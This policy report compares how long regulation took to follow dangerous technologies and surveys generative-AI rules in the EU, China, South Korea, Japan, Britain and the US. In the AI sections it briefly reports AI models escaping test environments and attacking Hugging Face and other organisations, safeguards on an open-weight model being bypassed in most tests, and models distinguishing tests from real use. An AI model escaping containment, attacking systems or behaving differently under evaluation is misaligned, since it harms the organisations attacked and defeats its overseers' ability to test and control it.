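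The death rate had already fallen by 70% before the federal standards had any effect, from 0.182 deaths per million vehicle miles in the mid-1920s to 0.055 in 1967, according to National Safety Council figures that Langlois and colleagues reproduce. Better roads, brakes and driving must account for much of this drop. But the rate fell by only 8% between 1957 and 1967, then by 39% in the next ten years. The timing suggests that the Act helped, but does not prove it, because Congress also imposed a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour after the 1973 oil crisis.

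Congress took 26 years to pass a national food and drug law after Peter Collier, the chief chemist of the US Department of Agriculture, proposed one in 1880. The 1906 Act prohibited adulterated drugs and false labels, but companies could still sell new medicines without testing them. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company dissolved sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The product, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people, many of them children. Federal inspectors could seize it only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. Congress responded within a year with the 1938 Act, which required manufacturers to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a drug was safe before they sold it.

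A West German company began selling the sedative thalidomide in 1957, and the drug caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide. It never went on general sale in the United States because the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey, acting under the 1938 Act, repeatedly refused to accept the safety data. Doctors had nevertheless given out trial samples, and officials identified 17 affected American births. In 1962 Congress required manufacturers to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. Thalidomide provided the political occasion, although the 1938 Act already covered the danger it posed.

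### Social media

The first recognisable social network, SixDegrees, opened in 1997, and Facebook followed in 2004. American law came early but did more to protect the companies than to restrain them. In 1996 Congress shielded websites from most liability for what their users post, and in 1998 it limited the collection of data from children under 13. Neither law dealt with how a platform recommends content or keeps people using it.

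Germany passed the first major law governing harmful content on large platforms in 2017, twenty years after the social network SixDegrees launched. The law gave platforms 24 hours to remove plainly unlawful posts after a complaint. The European Union adopted its Digital Services Act in 2022, and Britain adopted its Online Safety Act in 2023. In December 2025, Australia began enforcing a minimum age of 16 for accounts on major platforms.

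The harm done in the meantime is much harder to measure than the harm from burst boilers. UN investigators concluded in 2018 that Facebook had been useful to people spreading hatred in Myanmar, where an army campaign had driven more than 700,000 Rohingya abroad the year before, but nobody can say how much of the violence would have happened without it. Official advice on teenagers' mental health differs. In 2023 the US Surgeon General warned that there was not enough evidence to call social media safe for the young. Later that year the US National Academies found that research did not show social media to be changing adolescents' health across the population. Legislators were still arguing over whether social media caused harm at a stage when those regulating boilers in 1838 could count the deaths. There is still no agreed measure of whether the new laws work.

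### Faster responses

Electric lighting became a commercial service in New York in 1882, and insurers almost immediately faced claims for fires caused by bad wiring. They wrote their own wiring rules, which soon conflicted with one another. In 1894 William Henry Merrill, an engineer who had inspected electrical installations at the 1893 Chicago World's Fair, used insurers' money to set up a testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. In 1897, 15 years after the first commercial service, insurers, engineers and other trades agreed on a single National Electrical Code. As with boilers, the code was a private document that became binding when insurers made it a condition of cover or cities wrote it into their ordinances. The response was fast, but its effect must largely be inferred because there are no reliable counts of electrical fires and deaths from before and after 1897.

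The response to recombinant DNA was faster still. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues published a practical method for joining DNA from different organisms and copying it in bacteria. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues to pause certain experiments, and in February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions. The National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in June 1976, which bound researchers it funded but not private companies. It began to relax them within a few years, as experience suggested that the risks were smaller than many had feared. No known outbreak or injury preceded the guidelines, so the response was timely, but nobody can show how much harm it prevented.

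In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, the gases used in aerosol cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer that shields life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most aerosol uses in 1978. British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Its first version only required countries to halve production of the main gases over about a decade, which would not have stopped chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. Governments agreed in 1990 to phase out the gases completely, and the chlorine level peaked later that decade. Because the gases last so long, scientists do not expect the Antarctic ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition until about the 2060s.

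Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation, was born in England in July 1978. The British government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock in 1982, and in 1984 the committee recommended a licensing authority and a ban on keeping embryos for research beyond 14 days. Members of Parliament tried to ban embryo research altogether in 1985 but ran out of parliamentary time. The same year, the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing body, which supervised the field until Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in 1990. Legislation took twelve years, but for the last five of them researchers worked under much the same limits that the Act later made compulsory.

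### Comparing the intervals

Each starting date in the table is that of the technology's first wide use or the first prominent warning, whichever is clearer. A "general" rule covers the main danger across a country or a large market, so Alabama's steamboat law and the early speed limits don't count.

| Technology | Clock starts | First general binding rule | First rule that measurably cut harm | Years to each |
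|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers, US | 1816, explosions begin | 1838 | 1852 | 22 and 36 |
| Land boilers, US | 1869, call for compulsory inspection | 1908, Massachusetts only | Not established | 39 and unknown |
| Cars, US | 1908, Model T | 1966 | 1966, with other causes | 58 and 58 |
| Medicines, US | 1880, first proposal | 1906 | 1938 | 26 and 58 |
| Social media | 1997, SixDegrees | 2017, Germany | Not established | 20 and unknown |
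| Electrical wiring, US | 1882, first commercial service | 1897, through insurers and cities | Not established | 15 and unknown |
| Recombinant DNA, US | 1973, method published | 1976, for funded research | No known harm to cut | 3 and none |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | 1974, scientific warning | 1987 | 1990 | 13 and 16 |
| Embryo research, Britain | 1978, first birth | 1990 | No agreed measure of harm | 12 and none |

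The length of the delay depends heavily on the starting date. Manufacturers had sold chlorofluorocarbons since the 1930s, so the ozone response took more than fifty years if counted from first use, about as long as the response for cars. By the early 1950s, researchers at Cornell University were studying how car interiors injured people in crashes. Counted from that warning, car safety rules took about as long as the Montreal Protocol. The two cases therefore differ mostly in how long people used the product before anyone identified the danger, or at least the part of it that a manufacturer could remove.

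The gap between the first rule and the first effective one depends less on the choice of starting date. It was 14 years for steamboats (1838 to 1852) and 32 for medicines (1906 to 1938). In both cases the first Act did little about the main cause of death, so measuring only to that Act would make Congress appear to have caught up sooner than it did.

Even an effective rule often speeds up a change that companies have already begun. For example, railwaymen on American freight trains used to step between moving wagons to couple them, but railways began fitting automatic couplers after 1888 because these raised productivity as well as safety. Aldrich reports that the change sped up in 1889–90, when the Interstate Commerce Commission published its first accident statistics, and that Congress responded in 1893 by making the equipment compulsory. Coupling killed 1.73 of every thousand American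 train crew in 1889, 1.20 in 1895 and 0.78 in 1901. The rate had started to fall before the law could have had most of its effect, much as it had on the rivers before 1852.

Legislators could act quickly after a disaster. Congress passed the 1838 steamboat act within three months of the Moselle explosion, and the drug laws of 1938 and 1962 within about a year of the events that prompted them. But many disasters did not lead to prompt legislation. The Aetna disaster led to a failed bill, and the Helen McGregor disaster led to a research grant and another failed bill. The Sultana disaster killed several times as many people as the Moselle and Brockton explosions together, but according to ASME, a country preoccupied with reconstruction after the Civil War showed little interest in a full investigation. Congress did not overhaul the steamboat law until 1871.

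## What made some responses fast, and does AI share those conditions?

History suggests that seven conditions may speed up the response to a dangerous technology: a visible disaster with identifiable victims, a small number of producers, available substitutes, experts who agree, a party that pays for losses, a physical object that officials can inspect, and an existing body with authority. None guarantees speed. The explosion of the steamboat Helen McGregor killed dozens of people, but Congress didn't pass a steamboat safety law for another eight years. A response can also be fast without all seven, as when biologists agreed on precautions for recombinant DNA without a disaster to prompt them. In late 2026, AI only partly meets most of these conditions, and it comes closest in cybersecurity.

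### Disasters and victims

The 1938 drug law followed more than 100 deaths from one company's product. The victims of AI are more scattered, and a bank customer who loses savings to a cloned voice knows only about that one theft. Bengio and colleagues find that criminals' use of AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images is well documented, but that there is little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are.

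One of the clearest official warnings of 2026 followed test results. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that Britain's AI Security Institute had seen since it began tracking that ability in 2023, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reports that by late June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had publicly urged organisations to prepare. Officials recognised this danger within about two months, without a disaster, but their warning was not binding. Disasters seem to matter more when governments decide whether to make binding rules. Congress had known about exploding boilers for years but did not legislate until after the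 Moselle disaster.

### Few producers, many copies

DuPont had about a quarter of the world market for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), according to the environmental news site Dialogue Earth. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that an international treaty offered DuPont and a few other producers new, more profitable markets just as CFCs were becoming less profitable. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000) explains that American manufacturers also expected strict rules at home and wanted foreign competitors to face the same costs. Having few producers helped because the largest of them came to want the treaty.

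Only a few companies make the leading AI models, but open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not far behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured each open-weight model's gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its developer published the weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

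Other estimates come from *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by the research group Epoch AI; Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026); and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Source | Date | Ability compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | Mid-2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
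| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | About 3 months |

These figures do not show a clear trend. AISI found that the gap in hacking ability had narrowed from 6–10 months in 2025, but Barry's later estimate is at the top of AISI's new range, and the two used different tests. Developers may also have stronger private models, which would put open-weight models further behind than the table shows.

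Even the longest of these gaps is much shorter than the three years that the National Institutes of Health took to issue its recombinant DNA guidelines, the fastest binding response in the historical record above. A rule that covered only the leading closed models would therefore gain little time, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue. Legislators could extend the rule to open-weight developers, who are also few, but the rule would have to be in place before the models were released. Cutting CFC production eventually cut use because refrigerator makers needed fresh supplies, but a developer has to publish an open-weight model only once. After that, as AISI points out, nobody can withdraw the copies or monitor their use, and users can remove the safeguards.

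Smugglers also evaded the ozone treaty. DeSombre cites industry estimates that up to a fifth of the CFCs in use in the 1990s may have come from the black market, largely to refill old car air conditioners. That demand was bound to fade as the cars wore out. A downloaded AI model becomes outdated but doesn't wear out, and copying it is much easier than smuggling a canister of gas.

Anthropic tried to use the gap to give defenders a head start. In April 2026 it gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai could also build complete cyberattacks. Simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The researchers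 work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Barry's separate estimate also places GLM-5.3 roughly level with the best closed models of that spring.

### Substitutes

Buyers switched from CFCs to substitutes because the Montreal Protocol and new taxes left them little choice, even though many substitutes cost five to ten times as much. DeSombre disputes the common assumption that the treaty succeeded because substitutes were ready, reporting that DuPont stopped looking for most of them around 1980 and resumed only in 1986, when international regulation seemed likely. Dialogue Earth notes that DuPont had identified the leading alternative in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. Both accounts can be true, because a company may know how to make a chemical and see no market for it. The treaty worked more slowly where alternatives were less profitable. For example, governments delayed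 the phase-out of methyl bromide, a fumigant used mainly by strawberry and tomato growers.

The nearest thing AI has to a substitute is a closed model with working safeguards, which can cost much more. AISI compared two models on hacking tasks that both solved every time, and found that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task while the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, a 45-fold difference. For another pair of models, the difference was only about 2.5-fold. Open-weight models also let a hospital or bank keep its data on its own machines. Subsidies or legal duties might change these incentives, as taxes did for CFCs.

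A harder problem is that AI's useful and harmful abilities are often the same. Damage to the ozone layer was a side effect of refrigerants that chemists could remove while keeping the cooling. But the skill of finding flaws in a browser helps both an engineer repair them and an attacker exploit them.

### Experts who agree

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists clear scientific consensus among the reasons the Montreal Protocol worked and suggests similar cooperation for AI. But DeSombre points out that the ozone negotiations began while both the damage and the cost of preventing it were uncertain. Consensus probably mattered less than the fact that research could settle the argument, much as the Franklin Institute's experiments settled one about boilers.

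Some disputes about AI are of this kind. AISI and Barry used different tests and reached overlapping estimates of how far open-weight models trail in hacking. Forecasts are much harder to settle. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress will stall by 2030, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. Kapoor and Narayanan, who expect slow effects, were a writer and a senior adviser on that work, so people with their view can at least help summarise the evidence alongside people who are more worried. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) say in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that the possibility of human extinction deserves study, but they warn that many scenarios depend on capabilities nobody has yet demonstrated. Officials can strengthen cyber defences before that disagreement is resolved, but a halt to AI development would be much harder to justify.

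### Payment, inspection and authority

Boiler insurers had to pay when a boiler exploded, so they sent inspectors. If an attacker uses a downloaded AI model against a hospital, the hospital or its insurer bears the cost, the police may never find the attacker, and the developer may not know about the misuse. The developer is best placed to make the model safer, but it has little financial reason to do so unless a court or legislature makes it liable.

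The chips used to train AI models are easier to inspect than the models themselves, which are files. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties as the strongest precedents for binding AI rules, partly because inspectors can check whether countries comply. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, so two governments could in principle inspect most of it. Inspections would help them monitor the training of large models but would do less to control how models are used. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models within a year.

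Testing an AI model is also less dependable than pressure-testing a boiler. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a test could miss a dangerous capability.

Governments have bodies that can examine AI. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published its own assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking ability in September 2026, and AISI planned to test another open-weight model, Kimi K3, once its weights were public. Such tests inform defenders but come too late to stop the release. By contrast, the National Institutes of Health could attach conditions to research funding before an experiment began. Most AI risk management was still voluntary in early 2026, although a few jurisdictions had started to turn some practices into law.

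### Choosing cases by their outcome

The nine technologies above are too few to show which of the seven conditions matter, since there are 128 possible combinations even if each condition is simply present or absent. The conditions also come from those same nine cases, and it is easy to find an explanation for each outcome afterwards.

Writers also tend to choose cases because of how they ended. The Montreal Protocol is a popular case because it worked, but DeSombre warned in 2000 that its peculiarities make lessons hard to draw. It covered a limited number of mostly industrial chemicals, and the countries most worried about ozone were also those most responsible for the problem. AI scholars also often turn to nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites at least eight works on lessons from nuclear history or nuclear institutions.

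*Late lessons from early warnings*, the European Environment Agency's two volumes of case studies from 2001 and 2013, has the opposite bias. Most of the cases are warnings that nobody acted on. The agency acknowledged that the first volume had neglected false alarms, in which governments regulated a danger that turned out not to exist, and tried to correct this in the second. A fairer test would follow every credible warning from a given year, whatever happened next.

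Even a successful response can come too late to prevent a great deal of harm. American regulators caught up with the car after more than a million deaths. Asbestos causes illness so long after exposure that decades of further deaths were unavoidable by the time governments acted. The historical record also includes only societies that survived to correct their mistakes, so it offers some reassurance about harms from which people can recover, but very little about a catastrophe that would leave nobody able to regulate.

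### Is the speed new?

Earlier technologies, such as steam boilers, also changed while officials were trying to regulate them. Typical boiler pressures doubled about every 28 years between 1850 and 1890. AI is changing much faster. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a Lyptus Research study that measured the length of hacking tasks by the time a human would need. The length of task that AI models could complete had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At these rates, boiler pressure would rise by about 8% in three years and the AI measure would rise roughly 80-fold. Neither figure measures harm directly, but a boiler inspector's knowledge stayed current for much longer than knowledge of AI capabilities does now.

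Other modern technologies have improved about as quickly on a single measure. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $7 million in late 2007 to under $8,000 four years later, halving roughly every five months, according to US government figures. In 2008, before most of that fall, Congress barred health insurers and employers from discriminating based on genetic information. The law still applied after the price fell because it governed how people used the information. General-purpose AI is a harder case because it improves at many tasks at once, so regulators of medicine, banking and education may all have to respond together.

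The ozone treaty shows how fast an international rule can change once it exists. Two-thirds of the members could tighten the schedule for a chemical, and the change bound all of them six months after formal notice, without ratification. AI capability on the hacking measure doubles in about the same time.

### Early warnings and self-improvement

People who expect institutions to cope can reply that governments started unusually early. They met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's launch, and commissioned a scientific assessment of AI risks. By contrast, American steamboat boilers had been exploding for 14 years before the federal government paid for research into the cause. Companies have also acted, and twelve of them published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models.

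Early warnings alone have a poor record of prompting fast action. In 1898 a British factory inspector described the harm done by asbestos dust. The government took several partial measures but did not decide to ban white asbestos until 1998. AI differs in that public bodies now measure the danger repeatedly, which should shorten the recognition lag but does not give those bodies the power to act on what they find.

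The pessimists' best argument is that no earlier technology could do so much of the work of improving itself. Machine tools have long made better machine tools, and engineers design chips on computers, but people still had to direct each round of improvement. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gap between what AI can do and how well people and institutions together can control it. The gap widens whenever capability grows faster than control. They caution that neither capability nor control has an agreed unit of measurement, and that a widening gap may still leave an adequate margin of safety. AI can also strengthen control, as it did when defenders used Mythos Preview to find software flaws.

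AI does not yet do all of this research well. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including drafting short research articles, and concluded that the models could not yet replace its staff. This is weak evidence about how soon AI could run the coding and experiments that produce better models. If AI did that work, capabilities would grow faster and an early start would help less.

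## How quickly have the European Union, China and other governments made rules for generative AI?

Governments have taken between four months and more than five years to turn a first draft into binding rules for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, sound or video. China was the fastest. Its rules for public chatbots took effect less than nine months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. The European Union (EU) wrote much broader rules, but they placed no duties on companies that make general-purpose AI models until August 2025, and the EU could not fine those companies until August 2026.

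### The EU AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a kind of product safety law that sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. The draft banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and placed most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. A company that offered a chatbot would have had to do little more than make sure people knew they were talking to a machine.

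The draft had no category for a model without a particular purpose. If a recruitment firm had built a tool for ranking job applicants on top of another company's language model, the firm would have had to test and document the tool, including the data used to train it. But only the model's developer would have known what that data was, and the draft did not require the developer to share it.

Diplomats noticed this gap a year before ChatGPT's launch. Slovenia, then chairing the Council of member governments, raised general-purpose AI in November 2021, and France proposed duties for it in 2022. The Council agreed its position on 6 December 2022, six days after the launch, but left the detailed duties for the Commission to write later. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for specific duties on developers of general-purpose AI models. France, Germany and Italy then tried to replace binding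 duties with codes of conduct, and negotiators reached a compromise only in December 2023.

Under the compromise, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act identifies partly by the computing power used to train them, must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. For models already on the market in August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply, and many of those models will be obsolete by then.

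| Stage | Date | Months since previous stage | Months since ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the Act | April 2021 | – | – |
| OpenAI launches ChatGPT | November 2022 | 19 | 0 |
| Political deal | December 2023 | 12 | 12 |
| Act enters into force | August 2024 | 8 | 20 |
| General-purpose model duties apply | August 2025 | 12 | 32 |
| Commission can enforce those duties | August 2026 | 12 | 44 |
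| Stand-alone high-risk duties apply | December 2027 | 16 | 60 |
| High-risk duties for AI in products apply | August 2028 | 8 | 68 |

The EU was lucky to have a bill under discussion when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Negotiators took almost 32 months to turn the Commission's proposal into a political deal. If the Commission had first proposed the bill that November, negotiators working at the same pace would not have reached a deal until July 2025.

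The Commission's enforcement powers were due to start a year after the duties took effect, so it had no legal means to demand access to Mythos Preview when Anthropic restricted the model in April 2026. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI volunteered access to one of its models, while Anthropic declined a meeting about Mythos with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesman said the powers would start in August.

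### The Digital Omnibus on AI

On 19 November 2025, less than 16 months after the AI Act entered into force, the European Commission proposed to amend it. Under the original timetable, the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, were to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, attributes the need for change to late technical standards and to member states' delays in setting up the authorities and testing arrangements the Act required.

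The Commission had wanted the high-risk duties to start once it decided that standards and guidance were ready, or by a final date at the latest. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. Stand-alone systems now have until 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028, a delay of 12 months.

The amending law took just over eight months. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, negotiators had hoped to finish in late April 2026 but disagreed about the list of products covered by EU safety legislation. They reached a deal on 7 May. The law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline of 2 August. Companies had known about the deal since May, but the old deadline remained legally binding until that week.

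The delay's effects may last beyond the new dates, because systems already on the market when the high-risk duties start are largely exempt. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, a company that has lawfully sold one unit before the deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A scanner maker that launches a product in July 2028 could therefore keep selling it for years. Software developers who often redesign their products benefit less from this exemption.

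The Omnibus also weakened a duty to train staff. Companies previously had to ensure that employees who worked with AI understood it well enough, and now they have to take measures to support that understanding. But the Omnibus did not change the duties on general-purpose models, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes, and it added a ban.

From 2 December 2026, the EU bans selling or offering AI systems intended to make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban also covers general image generators that people can foreseeably and repeatedly use to make such material, if the provider has not taken reasonable steps to prevent this. Using any AI system to make such material is also illegal.

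The Commission's November proposal did not include this ban. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X got its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and girls in photographs, and the images spread publicly. Parliament and the Council then added the ban to a bill they were already considering. The ban took effect about eleven months after the scandal, which is very quick for the EU. As with Elixir Sulfanilamide in 1937, the victims were identifiable and few people defended the product.

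### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, gained its powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order changes and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff at the start, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

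The office already had a case to examine. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post.

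The AI Office sent model developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Requests about the hacking followed in October. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the office considered insufficient. The office asked developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

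By 6 December 2026 the Commission had not opened a formal investigation of either company or fined any developer under the general-purpose rules. It was preparing investigations that could begin in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Act may not cover the two incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during tests. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research, but some lawyers doubt that the Act extends to this. If they are right, the EU spent more than five years on a law that does not cover one of the first serious incidents after its powers began to take shape.

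### China's early rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft measures on generative AI on 11 April 2023. It took comments for a month, and the final version came into force on 15 August, just over four months after the draft. The regulator could move this quickly because it issued the rules with six other government bodies and did not need a vote in the legislature. It also had a model in its rules on "deep synthesis" (deepfakes and other synthetic media), which it had adopted five days before ChatGPT's launch.

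Although the consultation was short, it led to substantial changes. China's draft required AI output to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee, while the final measures require effective steps to improve accuracy. The regulator also dropped a three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced forbidden content, and exempted research and services that are not open to the public in mainland China.

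Companies whose chatbots could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the regulator, which had registered 346 generative AI services by March 2025. Providers must also uphold "core socialist values" and keep out content that might undermine state power, so China's quick rulemaking was partly censorship. The measures do little about open-weight models, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.3, once people abroad have downloaded them.

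China's labelling rules took longer. The regulator published a draft in September 2024, and the rules came into force on 1 September 2025. They require a visible or audible label on much AI-generated content, and a hidden one in the file's data. The EU's similar duty to mark AI output began eleven months later, and systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

Chinese officials have also enforced their rules on a large scale. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI, the regulator reported action against more than 3,500 AI products and the removal of about 960,000 pieces of content. These figures measure enforcement activity but not how much harm it prevented. China still chose not to combine its separate rules into one general AI law.

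### South Korea, Japan and Britain

South Korean legislators first introduced an AI bill in July 2020, nine months before the Commission's proposal. They later merged 19 bills into the AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly passed on 26 December 2024, according to the OECD. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies to tell people when they are using generative AI and sets extra rules for "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care and hiring.

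South Korea's penalties are small. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 30 million won, or about $21,000. The government has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, and the International Trade Administration, a US government agency, says officials will generally put off investigations too. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite* quotes ministry documents describing the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium".

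Companies were nevertheless confused. By late September 2026 the government's help desk had received 461 online queries, including 212 about the duty to disclose AI and 117 about what counts as high-impact, according to *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026), an article in the Korean newspaper ETNews. One complaint, which recalls the gap in the EU's first draft, is that Korean law requires the company offering an AI service to label its output, although the developer of the underlying model is often better placed to add an invisible mark. A bill to divide the duty between them was in committee. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reported that in November a Seoul lawyer warned that the Act also lacked adequate procedures for deciding who is responsible when an AI agent causes harm.

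Japan's government introduced an AI bill in February 2025, parliament passed it in May, and it was fully in force by September. The law sets up a national AI strategy body and asks companies to cooperate with government policy. Officials can investigate harmful uses and give advice, but the law contains no fines. Its quick passage is therefore a poor guide to how quickly Japan could have imposed duties that companies opposed.

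The United Kingdom has no general AI statute. In March 2023 the government asked existing regulators to apply five broad principles, such as safety and fairness, within their own fields. A new government promised in July 2024 to legislate for the most powerful models but repeatedly delayed a bill. Parliament has addressed narrower problems, and in June 2025 it criminalised creating an intimate image of an adult without consent. Ministers did not bring the offence into force until February 2026, after the Grok scandal.

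### What speed bought and cost

| Rule | First draft or bill | In force | Months between | Months after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, generative AI services | April 2023 | August 2023 | 4 | 9 |
| Japan, AI law | February 2025 | September 2025 | 6 | 33 |
| China, labelling | September 2024 | September 2025 | 12 | 33 |
| EU, general-purpose model duties | April 2021 | August 2025 | 51 | 32 |
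| South Korea, AI Basic Act | July 2020 | January 2026 | 66 | 38 |

China and Japan made the two fastest rules, and neither had to do the work that took the EU longest. China's regulator did not have to persuade a parliament or 27 governments, and Japan's legislators did not have to agree on penalties. When China had to specify technical details for its labels, it took three times as long as it had for its first measures.

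Haste also left less room for consultation. The Committee of the Regions, which represents the EU's local and regional governments, gave its opinion on the Digital Omnibus on 7 May 2026, the day negotiators reached their deal, so it can hardly have influenced the main terms. In South Korea, the public could comment on the decree detailing the AI Basic Act until 22 December 2025, according to the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*. Companies had to comply with the Act a month later.

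The fastest enforcement in democracies used existing laws. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI added privacy notices and controls and restored the service within about a month. In January 2026, within weeks of the Grok scandal, the Commission opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, and the British regulator Ofcom opened one under the Online Safety Act. These cases support Nelson's point that existing law is often the quickest response, although neither data protection law nor content law requires developers to stop an AI agent from breaking out of a test.

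EU legislators postponed the high-risk rules, even though these had been under discussion since 2021. They kept the original dates for the general-purpose rules, which negotiators had settled much later and in more of a hurry. The difference is most likely due to who had to carry out the rules. One office in Brussels supervises a fairly small number of model developers, whereas the high-risk rules apply to thousands of companies and depend on national authorities. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would serve as their point of contact.

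## What have the US Congress and the states done since 2022?

Between ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and early December 2026, the US Congress passed one notable law on generative AI, which deals with intimate images. It passed no law on the safety of frontier models (the most capable models at a given time), and some members repeatedly tried to stop the states from regulating AI. California's law on frontier models took effect twelve months after it was introduced. Congress passed its law on intimate images in about the same time, so slow procedure alone can't explain why it hasn't passed a safety law.

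### Hearings, an executive order and one statute

In March 2023 Merve Hickok, an AI policy advocate, told a House committee that the country lacked the laws and the government expertise to manage the changes under way. In May Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency to license powerful models. That autumn Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed-door forums with executives, researchers and campaigners. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) calls the secrecy a consequential mistake. The forums led to a report in May 2024 that left most of the rule-writing to committees. Its most concrete request was for $32 billion in emergency spending, as Jalonick (2024) reported in *Chuck Schumer-led group calls for $32 billion emergency spending on AI*.

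President Biden had already acted without Congress. His executive order of October 2023 used a 1950 defence production law to make developers of the most powerful models share their safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked it less than 15 months later, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

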